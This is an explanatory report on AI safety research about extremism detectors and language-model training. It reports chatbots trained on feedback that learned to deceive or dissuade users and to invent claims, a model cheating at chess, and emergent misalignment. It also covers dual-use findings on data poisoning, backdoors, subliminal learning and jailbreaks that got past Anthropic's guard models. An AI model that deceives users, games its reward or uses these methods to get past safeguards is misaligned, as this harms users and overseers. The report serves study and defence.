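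The researchers then used GPT-4o-mini as a judge to check the training conversations and remove harmful ones. They tried giving it a simple instruction, a list of principles, or a five-point harm scale, and also tried using the rejected conversations as bad examples. These methods often reduced the harm, but none was clearly best. In the booking task, filtering stopped the model from lying about bookings, but the model learned to talk people out of booking instead, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to travel in such bad weather. This happened even though the researchers had told the judge that hiding errors from the user was deception.

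Even if a judge misses only a few manipulative conversations, they can make up a large share of the training data, because the trainer favours the highest-rated conversations. Suppose 100 of 1,000 conversations are manipulative and a judge removes 90 of them. The ten it misses, which are the ones it is worst at recognising, are about 1% of what remains. But if users rate those ten most highly, and the trainer keeps the top sixteenth as good examples, they make up about 18% of the examples the model learns to imitate.

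The judge removed much of the harmful material from the therapy and political conversations, but the model could still learn harmful behaviour from the borderline examples that remained, so missed cases may not be the whole explanation. Mixing in ordinary safety training data didn't help much either, even when it made up to 75% of the total.

These users were simulated, and some situations were artificial, such as a booking tool that always failed, so the experiments can't predict how often a real chatbot would learn to manipulate people. They do show that a chatbot can learn to do this without anyone intending it. The researchers found the same pattern in Google's Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

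More recent work puts the judge's verdict into the reward itself. Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, trained small versions of Alibaba's Qwen3 to act as prosecutors in cases based on historical trials at the Old Bailey, London's criminal court. A larger Qwen model played the juror and stated its belief in a conviction from 0 to 1. Leaving aside a small bonus for correct formatting, the reward was

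*r* = *μ*₃ − *μ*₀

where *μ*₀ is the juror's belief at the start and *μ*₃ its belief after three rounds. With a sceptical juror, training raised the average change in belief from 0.49 to 0.86 for the smaller prosecutor. The number of invented claims rose from about one per case to more than six. Invented claims also became more common in two other settings, selling a house and giving nutrition advice, where the model had received no training.

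Dishonesty seemed to help the prosecutor, unlike in the experiments with British voters. Misrepresenting evidence, pressing the juror to change its belief and inventing facts were among the tactics most closely linked to success, although logical argument was linked to it too. One reason may be that the prosecutor had only a fixed list of evidence, so inventing more gave it new material, whereas a chatbot discussing politics already has plenty of real facts to draw on. The juror was also a language model, and may be easier to fool than a person, or at least easy to fool in different ways.

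Wei and colleagues got the best balance between persuasion and honesty by describing acceptable tactics to the model, training it on a few clean examples, and penalizing bad tactics. Teaching the model to detect its own inventions did not work reliably on its own. A manipulation detector therefore seems more useful alongside other measures than as the only safeguard. But in the main experiments, one model both played the juror and labelled the tactics, so a prosecutor could have learned tricks that this model missed in both roles. Developers should test a model trained this way with a judge that had no part in its training, and preferably with people.

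Training a model to persuade one audience can also make it more persuasive to others. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) reports that a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, trained to persuade one other model, also became better at persuading two models that were not used in its training. It remained less persuasive than the leading models, so a propagandist with access to a leading model would gain little from training a small one this way.

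### From flagging posts to watching people

The chatbot that picked out the vulnerable 2% had in effect learned to profile its users. Security agencies may want similar profiling for a better reason, such as finding people at risk of radicalisation before they turn to violence. *The Challenge and the Potential Promise of AI* (Millar, 2026) describes systems that could look for signs of grievance, isolation and a search for belonging in people's online conversations. Millar argues that these systems might help prevention workers step in early if used responsibly. He also warns that governments could use the same systems against political dissent and minority communities.

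A government would hardly have to change the detector to use it for surveillance. It could add up each account's scores, match the accounts to names, and watch the people with the highest scores. It could also retrain the same software with new labels to flag criticism of the government instead of support for terrorism. The signs Millar lists fit many lonely or angry people who will never hurt anyone, and would also fit many members of a persecuted minority.

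When few people are moving towards violence, even an accurate detector can be wrong about most of the people it flags. Suppose 100 people in a population of one million are moving towards violence, and a detector finds 90% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of everyone else. It flags 90 people correctly and 9,999 wrongly, so fewer than one in a hundred flags are correct. A platform acting on a wrong flag may delete a harmless post, but the police may question someone, search their home or stop them from travelling.

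The mistakes are unlikely to affect all groups equally. Liu and colleagues cite earlier research showing that hate speech detectors overestimate toxicity in text that mentions minority identities and in text by members of racial minorities. An agency that ranked people by such scores would watch minorities more closely, even if nobody intended it. Because academic collections lean towards Islamic movements, a detector trained on them may also flag ordinary religious language as a warning sign.

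Millar writes that, over decades of counterterrorism policy, governments have reused prevention powers for other purposes when political conditions changed. He gives no example of officials doing this with a radicalisation detector, so his essay can't show how common the problem is. The concern is still reasonable, because repurposing a detector takes little technical work and a government could do it in secret.

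Millar calls for human rights protections, democratic oversight and meaningful accountability, and says that few existing frameworks provide them adequately. These principles are sensible, but an agency could endorse them all without changing its practices. More specific rules would be easier to enforce. For example, a law could let an agency score posts but forbid it to rank people, or require it to delete account names after review and publish error rates for different communities.

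Urbina's team proposed checking who may use sensitive chemistry models and limiting how many molecules they can request. A company could put similar limits on a detector it hosts, but it can't enforce them once it hands over the weights. Von Csefalvay objected that such limits wouldn't stop a determined state. That objection is even stronger for detectors, since a government that wants to watch its critics can collect their posts and train its own.

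## Poisoned and contaminated training data

Harmful text can get into a model's training data because an attacker planted it or because the developer's own pipeline sent it to the wrong model. A few hundred planted documents can be enough to create a hidden fault. Accidental contamination has usually changed a model's behaviour only when harmful examples made up a large share of its training data.

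### How many documents an attacker needs

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025) found that the number of planted documents matters much more than their percentage of the training data. Researchers used to measure poisoning by percentage, which made large models look safer because even 0.1% of a huge dataset is more text than most attackers could plant.

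Researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, adding 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to each training set. They were trying to create a backdoor, a planted fault that appears only when a chosen trigger is present, in this case a phrase that would make the model write gibberish. The backdoor did not work with 100 documents, but with 250 it worked at every model size, even though the largest model had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

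A set of 250 poisoned documents is 0.025% of a collection of a million documents and 0.000025% of a collection of a billion. If an attacker always had to poison 0.025%, the larger collection would take 250,000 documents. If 250 are enough for both, adding clean text doesn't protect the model. One likely reason the number wouldn't grow is that larger models learn from fewer examples, which makes up for the extra clean text.

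The researchers chose gibberish because it is easy to measure, but it is more of a nuisance than a danger. They found the same pattern with a more worrying backdoor. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 (trained the finished model further on a smaller set of examples) to answer harmful requests whenever a trigger was present. The attack's success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the number of clean examples increased from 1,000 to 100,000.

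These were all language models that write text, so the figure of 250 may not apply to detectors. Detectors also tend to have much smaller training sets. If 250 planted posts were added to the roughly 1,850 that trained each English COUNTER detector, they would make up about one in eight posts, and a careful labeller might well notice them.

### Whether backdoors survive later training

Developers first pretrain a chatbot to predict huge amounts of text, then train it to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Souly and colleagues found that more training on clean text slowly weakened one of their backdoors, but they didn't test whether a backdoor planted in pretraining would survive safety training.

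In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested this on three small models. They poisoned only the pretraining data, then used clean data to train the models as agents that operate a computer by typing commands. The backdoor was meant to make an agent run a command the attacker chose. One kind of trigger could occur naturally in a user's request, while the other was a rare string that the attacker would have to put where the agent would read it. The table shows how often the finished agents produced the command at least once in 32 attempts at the same prompt.

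| Model size | Natural trigger | Rare string |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion parameters | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion parameters | 92.7% | 10.5% |

Without a trigger, the agents almost never produced the command, and they did about as well as clean models on ordinary tests. A developer who ran only those tests would have no reason to suspect anything.

However, this took roughly 500,000 poisoned documents, or 0.1% of the pretraining text. When Hu and colleagues cut the number to 2,500 and used the rare string, the largest model produced the command on only 1.4% of prompts, and that figure comes from a single training run. An attacker may therefore need only 250 documents to plant a simple fault in a freshly pretrained model, but neither study shows that so few can plant a dangerous fault that lasts.

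The attacker also has to get the documents into the training data. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated the chance that a comment posted on a random web page would get that far. They simulated the comments and didn't post any. About 3.4% of pages had a comment section, 71.9% of the comments survived when software extracted the page's text, and 5.5% of those pages passed the usual quality filters:

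0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

If 0.13% of an attacker's pages ended up in the training data, the attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to plant 250 documents. Automated spam campaigns could manage that. A team that copies a whole extremist forum is more exposed to poisoning, because the forum's members write everything on it and the team may do little filtering.

Graf and colleagues also trained models on text that favoured one company over a rival. After further training on clean data, the smallest model kept about 40% of the bias and the largest ones kept less than 15%. Hu and colleagues found the opposite trend for backdoors, which survived better in larger models. The trends may differ because a bias affects ordinary answers, which later training can correct, while a backdoor stays hidden until somebody uses the trigger. The largest model in either study had only 4 billion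 parameters, so it is unclear whether either trend continues in the leading models.

### Detectors that learn from their opponents

Attackers can often send text directly to the developers who train a guard model, whereas poisoning the web works only if a developer collects the right pages. With Rapid Response, attackers write part of the training set, and the pipeline generates more examples from what they wrote. *Rapid Poison* (Huang, Chang et al., 2026) found that poisoning 1% of such a training set could make a guard model flag up to 100% of a chosen kind of harmless request, or miss up to 96% of harmful requests that contained a trigger.

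Social media platforms have a similar problem if they use user reports as labels. An organised group could report a rival community's ordinary posts until a detector learned to flag them. This attack may appeal to extremists more than a backdoor would, since it needs no technical skill and silences people they dislike.

### Defences against planted data

One defence is to record every example's source, including the site, account and date, so that the team can delete everything from a bad source and retrain. Hu and colleagues recommend favouring trusted sources and screening the rest, but they warn that filters would have to catch nearly everything. For example, if an attacker plants 2,500 documents, a filter that removes 90% of them leaves 250.

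Teams can also cap how much they take from any one source. Because the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share, the cap should be a fixed number of documents, not a percentage. In a collection of a million documents, a limit of 0.1% per source would let one source supply 1,000. A cap works only if the team can tell which documents come from the same source, and one person may run hundreds of accounts.

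Before replacing a detector, a team should test the new version on clean examples that no user could have submitted. It should also report errors separately for each subject and type of user, since a low average error rate can hide the fact that a detector flags every post about one religion. But tests on clean examples won't reveal a backdoor unless they happen to include the trigger.

Human reviewers can look for what tests miss, especially when retraining adds a new class of harmful content. If 1% of the new examples are poisoned, a reviewer who reads 300 at random has a 95% chance of seeing at least one:

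1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95

With 250 poisoned documents in a million, the chance falls to about 7%. Review is therefore practical for a detector's retraining set but not for text from the whole web. The reviewer also has to recognise the poisoned example, which is difficult when the unpoisoned examples are attempted jailbreaks too. Huang and colleagues had a language model screen submitted jailbreaks, and it missed about 10% of the poisoned ones and wrongly rejected about 4% of the others.

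### Emergent misalignment

A lab that builds detectors may keep propaganda, jailbreaks and a generator close to the data for its main models. Some of this material could end up in a main model's training by mistake, for example if someone mislabels a file.

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues found that training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it behave badly in general, which they called emergent misalignment. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) reports that Betley's team fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for code, paired with answers that contained security flaws. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI got the same effect by training on bad advice about health, law, money and other subjects. After training on bad advice about car maintenance, GPT-4o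 suggested robbing a bank to a user who needed money quickly.

The size of the effect depends heavily on the questions asked. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that Betley's team found misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions it picked for their interesting results, but only 6% of the time on 48 questions it chose in advance.

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that the effect did not appear when the training code was secure, or when it was insecure but framed as educational. This is encouraging for detectors, which learn to label harmful text rather than present it as help. The risk is probably greater for a generator trained to write propaganda on request.

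Wang and colleagues attribute the effect to what a model learns in pretraining, including how different kinds of people talk. They found a pattern of internal activity that was strongest on quotes from morally questionable characters, and named it the "toxic persona". Training on bad answers made this pattern more active. The researchers made the original GPT-4o misaligned by artificially strengthening the pattern, and improved the behaviour of the misaligned models by suppressing it.

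"Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment" also tested how much bad data it takes to misalign a model by mixing good and bad examples. Misalignment appeared when 25% of the health advice was wrong, but insecure code had to make up 75% of the data. A few propaganda posts that slip into a large fine-tuning set are therefore unlikely to cause emergent misalignment, unless somebody designed them to poison the model. The "toxic persona" feature inside the model was already more active when only 5% of the data was bad, so a lab could use it as an early warning. Fine-tuning on about 120 examples of secure code almost eliminated the misalignment.

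Wang and colleagues also tested a helpful-only version of GPT-4o, the same kind of model that Anthropic used as a generator. It wasn't generally malicious, but it sometimes suggested suicide to a vulnerable user without being asked. A lab should therefore keep such a model away from the public, even if the lab uses it only to write test data.

### How common emergent misalignment is

Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the insecure-code result in GPT-4o, but only two of the 12 open-weight models they tested showed it consistently. Both had more than 200 billion parameters. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) found worse alignment in all four of the large models it tested, which fits this pattern.

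Smaller models are still vulnerable to other kinds of bad data. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) trained four models with 7 to 27 billion parameters on subtly harmful medical, legal and security advice. Between 17% and 35% of the models' answers to Betley's eight selected questions were misaligned. Those questions probably exaggerate the problem, but models trained on good advice almost never gave misaligned answers.

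Stopping training early often helps prevent misalignment. In five of the seven cases where Schreiber and Goldstein's open-weight models became misaligned, an earlier version had learned at least 90% of the coding task without becoming significantly misaligned. A lab can save several versions during training and test each one, which takes less work than finding every bad example.

Vetter and colleagues also compared text written by people with text written by a model. They searched a million web documents for the ones that most strongly activated features linked to misalignment, and many of these were about villains, manipulation and domination. Fine-tuning on lightly cleaned versions of these documents mostly made the models incoherent. They also had GPT-4o-mini write new questions and answers inspired by the same documents. A model trained on these stayed mostly coherent, and up to 10.4%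 of its answers were misaligned. The figure for the same model was about 4% when the questions and answers were inspired by random web documents.

This suggests that a generator's output is more dangerous to a lab's main model than real posts are. But the documents were ordinary web pages, not extremist propaganda, and it is unclear whether the difference came from the question-and-answer format or from the way models write. A lab that turns real propaganda into chat examples could lose any protection that the original format provided.

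*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (Askin, Ustaomeroglu et al., 2026) found that misalignment spreads more easily between similar tasks than between different tasks on the same subject. For example, a model that learned to give bad medical advice was more likely to give bad financial advice than to write a bad medical summary. A lab checking a model for contamination from a propaganda generator should therefore test it on other persuasive writing, not just on questions about extremism.

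### Subliminal learning

Filtering out harmful text may not make training data safe if a harmful model wrote the rest. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that models can pass on traits through unrelated data, an effect they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes a design in which researchers tell a "teacher" model to love a certain animal and have it continue lists of numbers. They remove anything that isn't a number and fine-tune a "student", a fresh copy of the same model, on the rest. The student sometimes comes to prefer the same animal. Askin and colleagues report that Cloud's team also passed on misalignment this way, using numbers, code or written reasoning from a misaligned teacher.

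Researchers have since passed more complicated behaviour from one model to another. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher model to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a female name. A student model trained only on number sequences from that teacher answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with a female name and none with a male name. In another test, a student trained on numbers from a teacher that cheated at chess tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model.

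Nief and colleagues argue that the effect is too fragile to pass on behaviour reliably. They used LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on and leaves the original model unchanged. In their best result for wolves with Qwen's usual opening instructions, the student named the animal 50.4% of the time, up from 8.9%. This fell to about 13% when they removed those instructions from the test. The effect disappeared when they trained the whole model instead.

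Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, did get the effect when training a whole model, though one with only 160 million parameters. They also found some transfer between different models, which Cloud's team had not found. The table shows how often a student was more likely than every comparison student to name the target animal, and the median gain in probability when this happened.

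| Teacher and student | Share of runs | Median gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights and order of data | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different model families | 14% | 2.5 |

Subliminal learning can therefore occur without LoRA, but it is much weaker when the models are unrelated. If a lab's generator is a version of its main model, training the main model on the generator's harmless examples could pass on the generator's traits, even though a filter would find nothing wrong with the examples.

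Checking the text is even less useful when the generator scores text instead of writing it. Askin and colleagues had student models write their own answers, while a misaligned teacher only scored the probability it assigned to each word. The students still became misaligned, and more so than students trained on the teacher's answers. An aligned teacher could reverse the misalignment.

A lab should record which model wrote or scored every training example and keep even the generator's harmless output away from its main models. Using a generator from another model family would reduce the risk further. There is no evidence that storing harmful text or running a generator nearby affects other models, because a student model has to train on something its teacher wrote or scored to inherit its traits. The students in the experiments got all their fine-tuning data from one teacher, and a small amount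 of a teacher's output in a large, mixed training set would probably have less effect. A detector might inherit traits too, but it could express them only through its scores.

### When toxic data helps

Removing all toxic text from pretraining can make a model harder to control. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained versions of Olmo, a language model with about 1 billion parameters, on clean web text mixed with posts from the forum 4chan. They kept the amount of clean text constant and raised the share of 4chan posts from 0% to 25% in steps of five percentage points.

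Models trained on more 4chan data generated more toxic text, but they also became better at recognising toxicity. With activation steering, models trained on a moderate amount of 4chan data were less toxic than models trained on none, though toxicity rose again when the amount was too large.

Li and colleagues explain this by how models store concepts. A model represents a concept as a direction in its activations, but it has more concepts than it has room for, so some directions overlap. For a concept with direction *v*ᵢ, they measured the overlap as

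*E*ᵢ = max |*v*ᵢ · *v*ⱼ|, over all other concepts *j*

where every direction has length 1. A score of 0 means the concept overlaps with no other, and 1 means it lies along the same line as another. In a toy model, a concept that was rare in the training data overlapped more with others. If toxicity is a rare concept, steering a model away from it may also damage unrelated abilities. Seeing more toxic text gives the model a more distinct idea of toxicity, which is easier to suppress.

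The result is a good reason to keep some hateful posts, especially if the model may later become a detector, but not to add an extremist archive. The smallest share of 4chan data added was 5%, about a hundred times the share of extremist and hateful documents that Nikolaev and Mattheis estimated for ordinary web text. The benefit also depends on steering, which anyone who downloads an open-weight model can switch off, and they would then have a more toxic model than they would have had otherwise.

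### Canary strings

Developers can filter out a harmful dataset more easily if its makers put a canary string, which is a long random code, in every file. Developers can then search their training data for the code and drop the files that contain it. They can also prompt a finished model with the start of the code. If the model completes it, the model probably trained on a marked file, though it may only have trained on a web page that quoted the code.

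A canary string is a unique code placed in a document so that developers can find the document and leave it out of training data. This works only if every developer searches for the code and every copy keeps it. People may copy a post without the code, translate it or take a screenshot. BIG-bench, a large collection of tests for language models, has a canary string, but OpenAI's "GPT-4 Technical Report" (2023) disclosed that parts of BIG-bench had still got into the training data.

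Rewriting is a growing problem because developers now use models to rephrase web text before training on it. Graf and colleagues found that rewriting removed planted strings of unnatural text but kept about two thirds of planted claims. Canary strings are also highly unnatural, so rewriting could easily remove them and keep the propaganda they mark.

A canary string also doesn't stop an attacker, who won't mark poisoned documents and can delete the string from stolen ones. It can help sympathisers find a leaked archive, since anyone who knows the string can search the web for it. The owners can run the same search and ask websites to take copies down, so the string is probably still worth adding. For synthetic data, the string should be added to everything the generator writes, including the harmless examples, because a developer checking only for harmful text would otherwise keep them.

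## Evasion, retraining and the secrecy of detectors

Retraining gives attackers a chance to poison a detector, but an operator can't leave the old version running indefinitely. Once a detector starts removing posts, the people who write them change how they write, and the detector catches fewer. The operator retrains it on examples it missed and redeploys it, and the writers adapt again.

A detector's misses are hard to collect because it didn't flag them. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic looks for them by having Claude assess each conversation for misuse right after it answers. At a false positive rate of 1%, Claude Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labelled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. Since June 2026 this check has revealed large-scale misuse that Anthropic's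 other methods had not found, and the company has used it to improve other detectors. A 1% false positive rate would be far too high for blocking people, but it is workable for choosing which conversations to examine. The 78% is measured against another classifier's labels, so it doesn't account for misuse that both systems missed.

### Evasion as a game

Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, gave the first formal account of this cycle, using spam filters as their test case. They treat it as a game between a classifier and an adversary who can alter harmful messages but not harmless ones. Every alteration costs the adversary something, so it is worth changing a message *x* into a new version *x*′ only if

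*W*(*x*, *x*′) < Δ*U*

where *W* is the total cost of the changes and Δ*U* is what the adversary gains when the message gets through. The cost includes any loss of meaning. A spammer won't disguise an email so thoroughly that it no longer sells the product.

In a test by Dalvi and colleagues with 2,412 ordinary emails and 481 spam emails, a standard filter missed 94 of the spam emails. They then simulated a spammer who knew exactly how the filter worked and could add up to 20 words to each email, and the filter missed all 481. They also built a filter that calculated how such a spammer would alter each email and corrected for it, and it missed only 93. It did so well partly because the spammer used exactly the strategy it was designed to counter, which a real opponent might not.

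The researchers ran the game for many rounds. In each round, the spammer trained a copy of the latest filter on that filter's decisions and used the copy to plan the next emails. The filter's performance kept alternating between two levels. Words that the spammer added in one round became common in spam, so the next filter stopped treating them as a sign of ordinary email. The spammer then dropped them, the following filter again treated them as a sign of ordinary email, and the spammer could reuse them.

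A game like this settles if it reaches a Nash equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing only its own strategy. Dalvi and colleagues proved that one always exists in a simplified version, in which each change to a message is either impossible or reduces the adversary's gain by a fixed amount. To find it, though, both sides would need to know the probability of every possible message. In practice, opponents have no reason to keep trying if every alteration that gets past the detector would leave them worse off overall, but the cycle continues if retraining closes one easy route and leaves or reopens another.

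Extremist recruitment material has to make sense to people who don't yet know the group's language, so disguising it heavily to evade a detector defeats its purpose. Disguise hinders established members much less because they already know the code. A detector may therefore do more to limit open recruitment than to stop members talking to each other.

### How extremists get past detectors

In GIFCT's *Artificial Intelligence Working Group Report* (2025), independent experts write that extremists use generative models to produce and refine text, images, video and coded messages, often to evade moderation. If these tools make it easier to disguise content, doing so will be worthwhile more often. The experts based their assessment on known attacks and their own experience, not on counts of posts, so it is unclear how common each tactic is.

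Altered images and video are well documented, most clearly in the many versions of the Christchurch video. The evidence on altered spelling is less direct. *Learning from the Worst* (Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues, 2020) cites experiments in which small spelling changes made detectors miss hate speech, and notes that people often try to evade such systems in practice. But researchers made the changes in those experiments, so the results don't show how much extremists rely on the tactic.

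Extremists can also avoid a good detector by moving to another service. The GIFCT experts warn that extremists target the most permissive or least prepared services, and that small AI companies are particularly vulnerable. This makes a detector's success hard to judge, because a large platform would record the same drop in propaganda whether extremists gave up or moved to a small platform with nobody to review posts.

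Gaps in detector coverage within a single company create the same weakness, because no one needs a jailbreak to get past a detector that isn't running. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, reports that one such gap lasted 11 months.

### Four rounds of hate speech

Vidgen and colleagues measured the cycle by hiring 20 people to write texts that would fool a hate speech detector, either hateful texts that looked harmless or the reverse. The writers produced roughly 10,000 texts in each of four rounds, and the researchers retrained the detector on the new texts between rounds. From the second round on, half the texts were small edits of existing ones that reversed the correct label.

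The table shows how often the texts in each round fooled the detector then in use, and that detector's macro-F1 scores, out of 100, on two fixed test sets.

| Round | Data added before this round | Texts that fooled the detector | Score on round 1 texts | Score on round 4 texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 public datasets | 54.7% | 44.8 | 60.9 |
| 2 | Round 1 texts | 34.3% | 90.2 | 60.9 |
| 3 | Round 2 texts | 27.8% | 91.4 | 74.8 |
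| 4 | Round 3 texts | 27.7% | 92.0 | 76.0 |

The error rate halved over the four rounds but barely changed in the last one. The writers were also improving, and from round 3 they took inspiration from real hateful posts, so the detector probably improved more than the error rates suggest.

The test scores are a fairer comparison because every detector was tested on the same texts. The first retraining doubled the score on round 1 texts but did not improve it on round 4 texts, so the detector had learned only the tricks it had just seen. Retraining on round 2 texts helped much more widely, perhaps because in that round the writers worked through a list of known weaknesses and supplied the edited pairs. An operator who collects only the latest misses may therefore always miss the next tricks writers use.

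Old examples also remain useful. A detector trained only on round 4 texts scored 72.3 on round 1 texts, compared with 92.0 for the one trained on the public datasets and rounds 1 to 3. Keeping old examples might also have prevented the endless back and forth in the spam experiment. But the operator then has to store a growing archive of harmful text.

Some kinds of hate were much harder to detect than others. The detectors misclassified 55.4% of texts expressing support for hateful groups, people or events, compared with 18.2% of threats. Support is the category closest to extremist propaganda, although the dataset has only 207 examples of it.

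Accuracy on HateCheck, a separate set of 3,728 test texts, rose from 60% for the first detector to 95% for the last. The list of weaknesses that the writers used in round 2 overlaps with what HateCheck tests, which makes this gain less impressive. In the final round of writing, a detector that scored 95% on the standard test still misclassified more than a quarter of the texts.

### Attacks on Anthropic's guard models

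Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, guard models that block help with weapons, have faced more determined opponents. The 2025 version cut the success rate of synthetic jailbreak attempts from 86% to 4.4%. Sharma and colleagues report that it increased the computing required by 23.7%, and that the small rise in refusals could have been due to chance.

A success rate of 4.4% still gives a persistent attacker good odds. If every attempt had the same independent chance, ten attempts would succeed at least once 36% of the time:

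1 − (1 − 0.044)¹⁰ ≈ 0.36

With 100 attempts, the figure would be 99%. Real attempts aren't independent, since an attacker can repeat a method that never works or build on one that nearly worked. A successful attempt may also answer only one question, and building a weapon requires answers to many. Anthropic therefore worries most about universal jailbreaks, single methods that work on a range of questions.

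An early prototype withstood 183 people who spent more than 3,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, but it also refused far too many harmless requests. In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack the improved version for a week. Participants had to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 people who got past at least one question spent about 3,700 hours on the challenge. Four people passed all eight questions after the first five days, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

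Anthropic points out two ways in which the challenge was easier than a real attack. An automatic grader immediately told participants whether an answer was good enough, while a real attacker would have to try the instructions to find out. Anthropic also didn't update the guard models during the week. Both points are fair, but a state weapons programme could spend far longer than a week on an attack.

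### The 2026 revision

Before revising the system, Anthropic found that attackers could get past it by splitting up a harmful request or disguising the answer. Cunningham and colleagues therefore switched to a single detector that checks the request and the answer together. To save compute, they had a smaller detector check every exchange and pass only suspicious ones to a larger detector. In the final version, a probe does the first check.

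The researchers paid people to attack each version. They recorded a serious vulnerability whenever a single method got answers to more than five of eight questions, with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| Version | Serious holes | Attempts | Holes per million attempts | Ordinary requests refused | Added computing cost (older design = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate detectors for requests and answers | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 0.073% | 100 |
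| One detector that sees both | 2 | 226,000 | 8.8 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Small detector, then a larger one | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Probe, then a larger detector | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The clearest improvement is the lower cost. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the final version adds only about 1% to the cost of running a model. It also reports a refusal rate 87% lower than the original system's. But when the researchers retested the older design, it refused only 0.073% of requests, so most of that drop seems to come from something other than the new design, such as how they set the thresholds.

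The final version is probably more robust than the older design, but this test doesn't establish by how much. At the older design's rate, 198,000 attempts would have found about 3.7 serious vulnerabilities on average, and would have found one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The researchers also changed the questions and the rewards between versions.

Jailbreaks used to make the model less useful to the attacker by reducing its capability. Cunningham and colleagues found that two methods for disguising requests and answers reduced Claude Opus 4's score on a set of hard science questions from 74.2% to 32.3% with one method and 49% with the other, which corresponds to a high *W* in the spam game. They warned that attackers could probably find methods that reduce capability less.

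*Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) tested an automated attack on three Claude models protected by Anthropic's guard models. The attack got past the latest deployed detector with 92% to 100% of 25 harmful biology prompts, and the models lost less than 5% of their capability. Twenty-five prompts is a small sample, but the result is too lopsided to be luck. Expert attackers with automated tools had also found universal jailbreaks for the version that paired a small detector with a larger one, although the paid participants had not. The low rates in the table are therefore a better guide to manual attacks than to automated ones by a well-funded attacker.

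The problem isn't limited to Anthropic. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2025) found that skilled attackers could get past the safeguards of leading models about half the time with ten attempts. It also reports some evidence that getting around safeguards is becoming cheaper relative to building them. Its examples are poisoning and harmful fine-tuning, so they don't tell us much about the cost of evading a detector.

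### A full cycle in three weeks

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, with guard models against cyberattacks. Researchers at Amazon found a way to get past them and have the model identify software vulnerabilities. On June 12, after learning of their report, the US government imposed export controls. Anthropic suspended the model for everyone because it could not reliably check users' nationality.

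Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes how the company then trained a new detector that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. That figure covers one known technique, so it doesn't show how well the detector would work against a new one. The detector also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Access returned on July 1.

The bypass probably didn't justify so much disruption. Anthropic found that weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the one piece of attack code in the report. It is now working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a scale for judging how serious a jailbreak is. In the draft, the rating depends on how much the jailbreak adds to existing tools, how many tasks it works for, how easy it is to turn into an attack, and how easy it is to find. Platforms could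 use similar criteria for propaganda. For example, an altered video that a few existing supporters watch doesn't justify a change that affects millions of other uploads.

### The cost to bystanders

An operator who can't retrain quickly may lower the threshold instead, so that altered propaganda scores high enough to be flagged. This also flags more harmless content. As an illustration, suppose that the Home Office's video detector had to lower its threshold in this way, and that its false positive rate rose from 0.005% to 0.1%. On a site with 5 million uploads a day, nearly all of them harmless, the number of false flags a day would rise from 250 to

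5,000,000 × 0.001 = 5,000

If one analyst can check 250 videos a day, the site now needs 20 analysts. If 100 of the day's uploads are propaganda and the lower threshold only restores the original catch of 94, fewer than 2% of flags are correct, down from 27%. Over a year, the detector would wrongly flag about 1.8 million videos. The propagandists' evasion has therefore burdened other people, even though the detector catches as much propaganda as before.

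Operators sometimes make this tradeoff deliberately. Anthropic set Fable 5's cyber detectors to block many requests that it knew were probably harmless, and calls this a "safety margin". An attacker who gets slightly past the detector reaches only low-risk material. The margin works, but it blocks users' harmless requests every day, even when nobody is attacking.

Retraining can also make a detector flag more harmless texts as hateful. After retraining on the round 1 data, Vidgen and colleagues' detector correctly classified 91% of the hateful texts in HateCheck but only 67% of the harmless ones, fewer than before. This may be partly because about two-thirds of the round 1 data was hateful. Later rounds had equal numbers of hateful and harmless texts, and the final detector correctly classified 93% of the harmless texts in HateCheck.

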